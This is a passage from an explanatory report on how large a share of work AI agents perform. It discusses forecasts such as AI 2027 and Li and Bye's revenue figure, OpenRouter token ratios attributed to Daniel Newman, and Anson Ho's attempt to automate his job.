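Substitution doesn't belong in an answer to Grace's question, because an agent that does work no person would have done is still supplying labour. Without it, the central result is 12 million. Total computing capacity doesn't affect the agent share, because it multiplies the work of agents and tools equally. If agents use 30% of the computing power and succeed 40% of the time, while tools use the other 70% and succeed 80% of the time, agents do 0.12/0.68, or about 18%, of the successful work.

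### Forecasts of agents and of AI in general

AI 2027 forecasts a million AI copies that count as agents because they do research with little human help, but the forecast covers one use at one company in a scenario where progress is very fast. Li and Bye's figure of $1 trillion is an extrapolation of all the leading developers' revenue. It includes both chat subscriptions and coding agents, so it could prove correct whether the agent share is large or small.

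Daniel Newman, who heads the research firm Futurum Group, forecasts agents' token use separately from people's. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that agents used five times as many tokens as people on the service OpenRouter in August 2026, and that Newman expects the ratio to reach ten and keep rising. A ratio of ten would raise agents' share of tokens only from 84% to 91%, excluding traffic that OpenRouter classes as mixed. The forecast is also a poor guide to how much labour agents will do, because more than 85% of their tokens were text that a model had already processed.

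In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task he set. Hong and colleagues report that he expected this to change by the end of the decade, a prediction that a future test could check more directly. His forecast concerns what AI will be able to do in one job, and it could come true whether an employer uses a tool that a person runs step by step or an agent that works alone.
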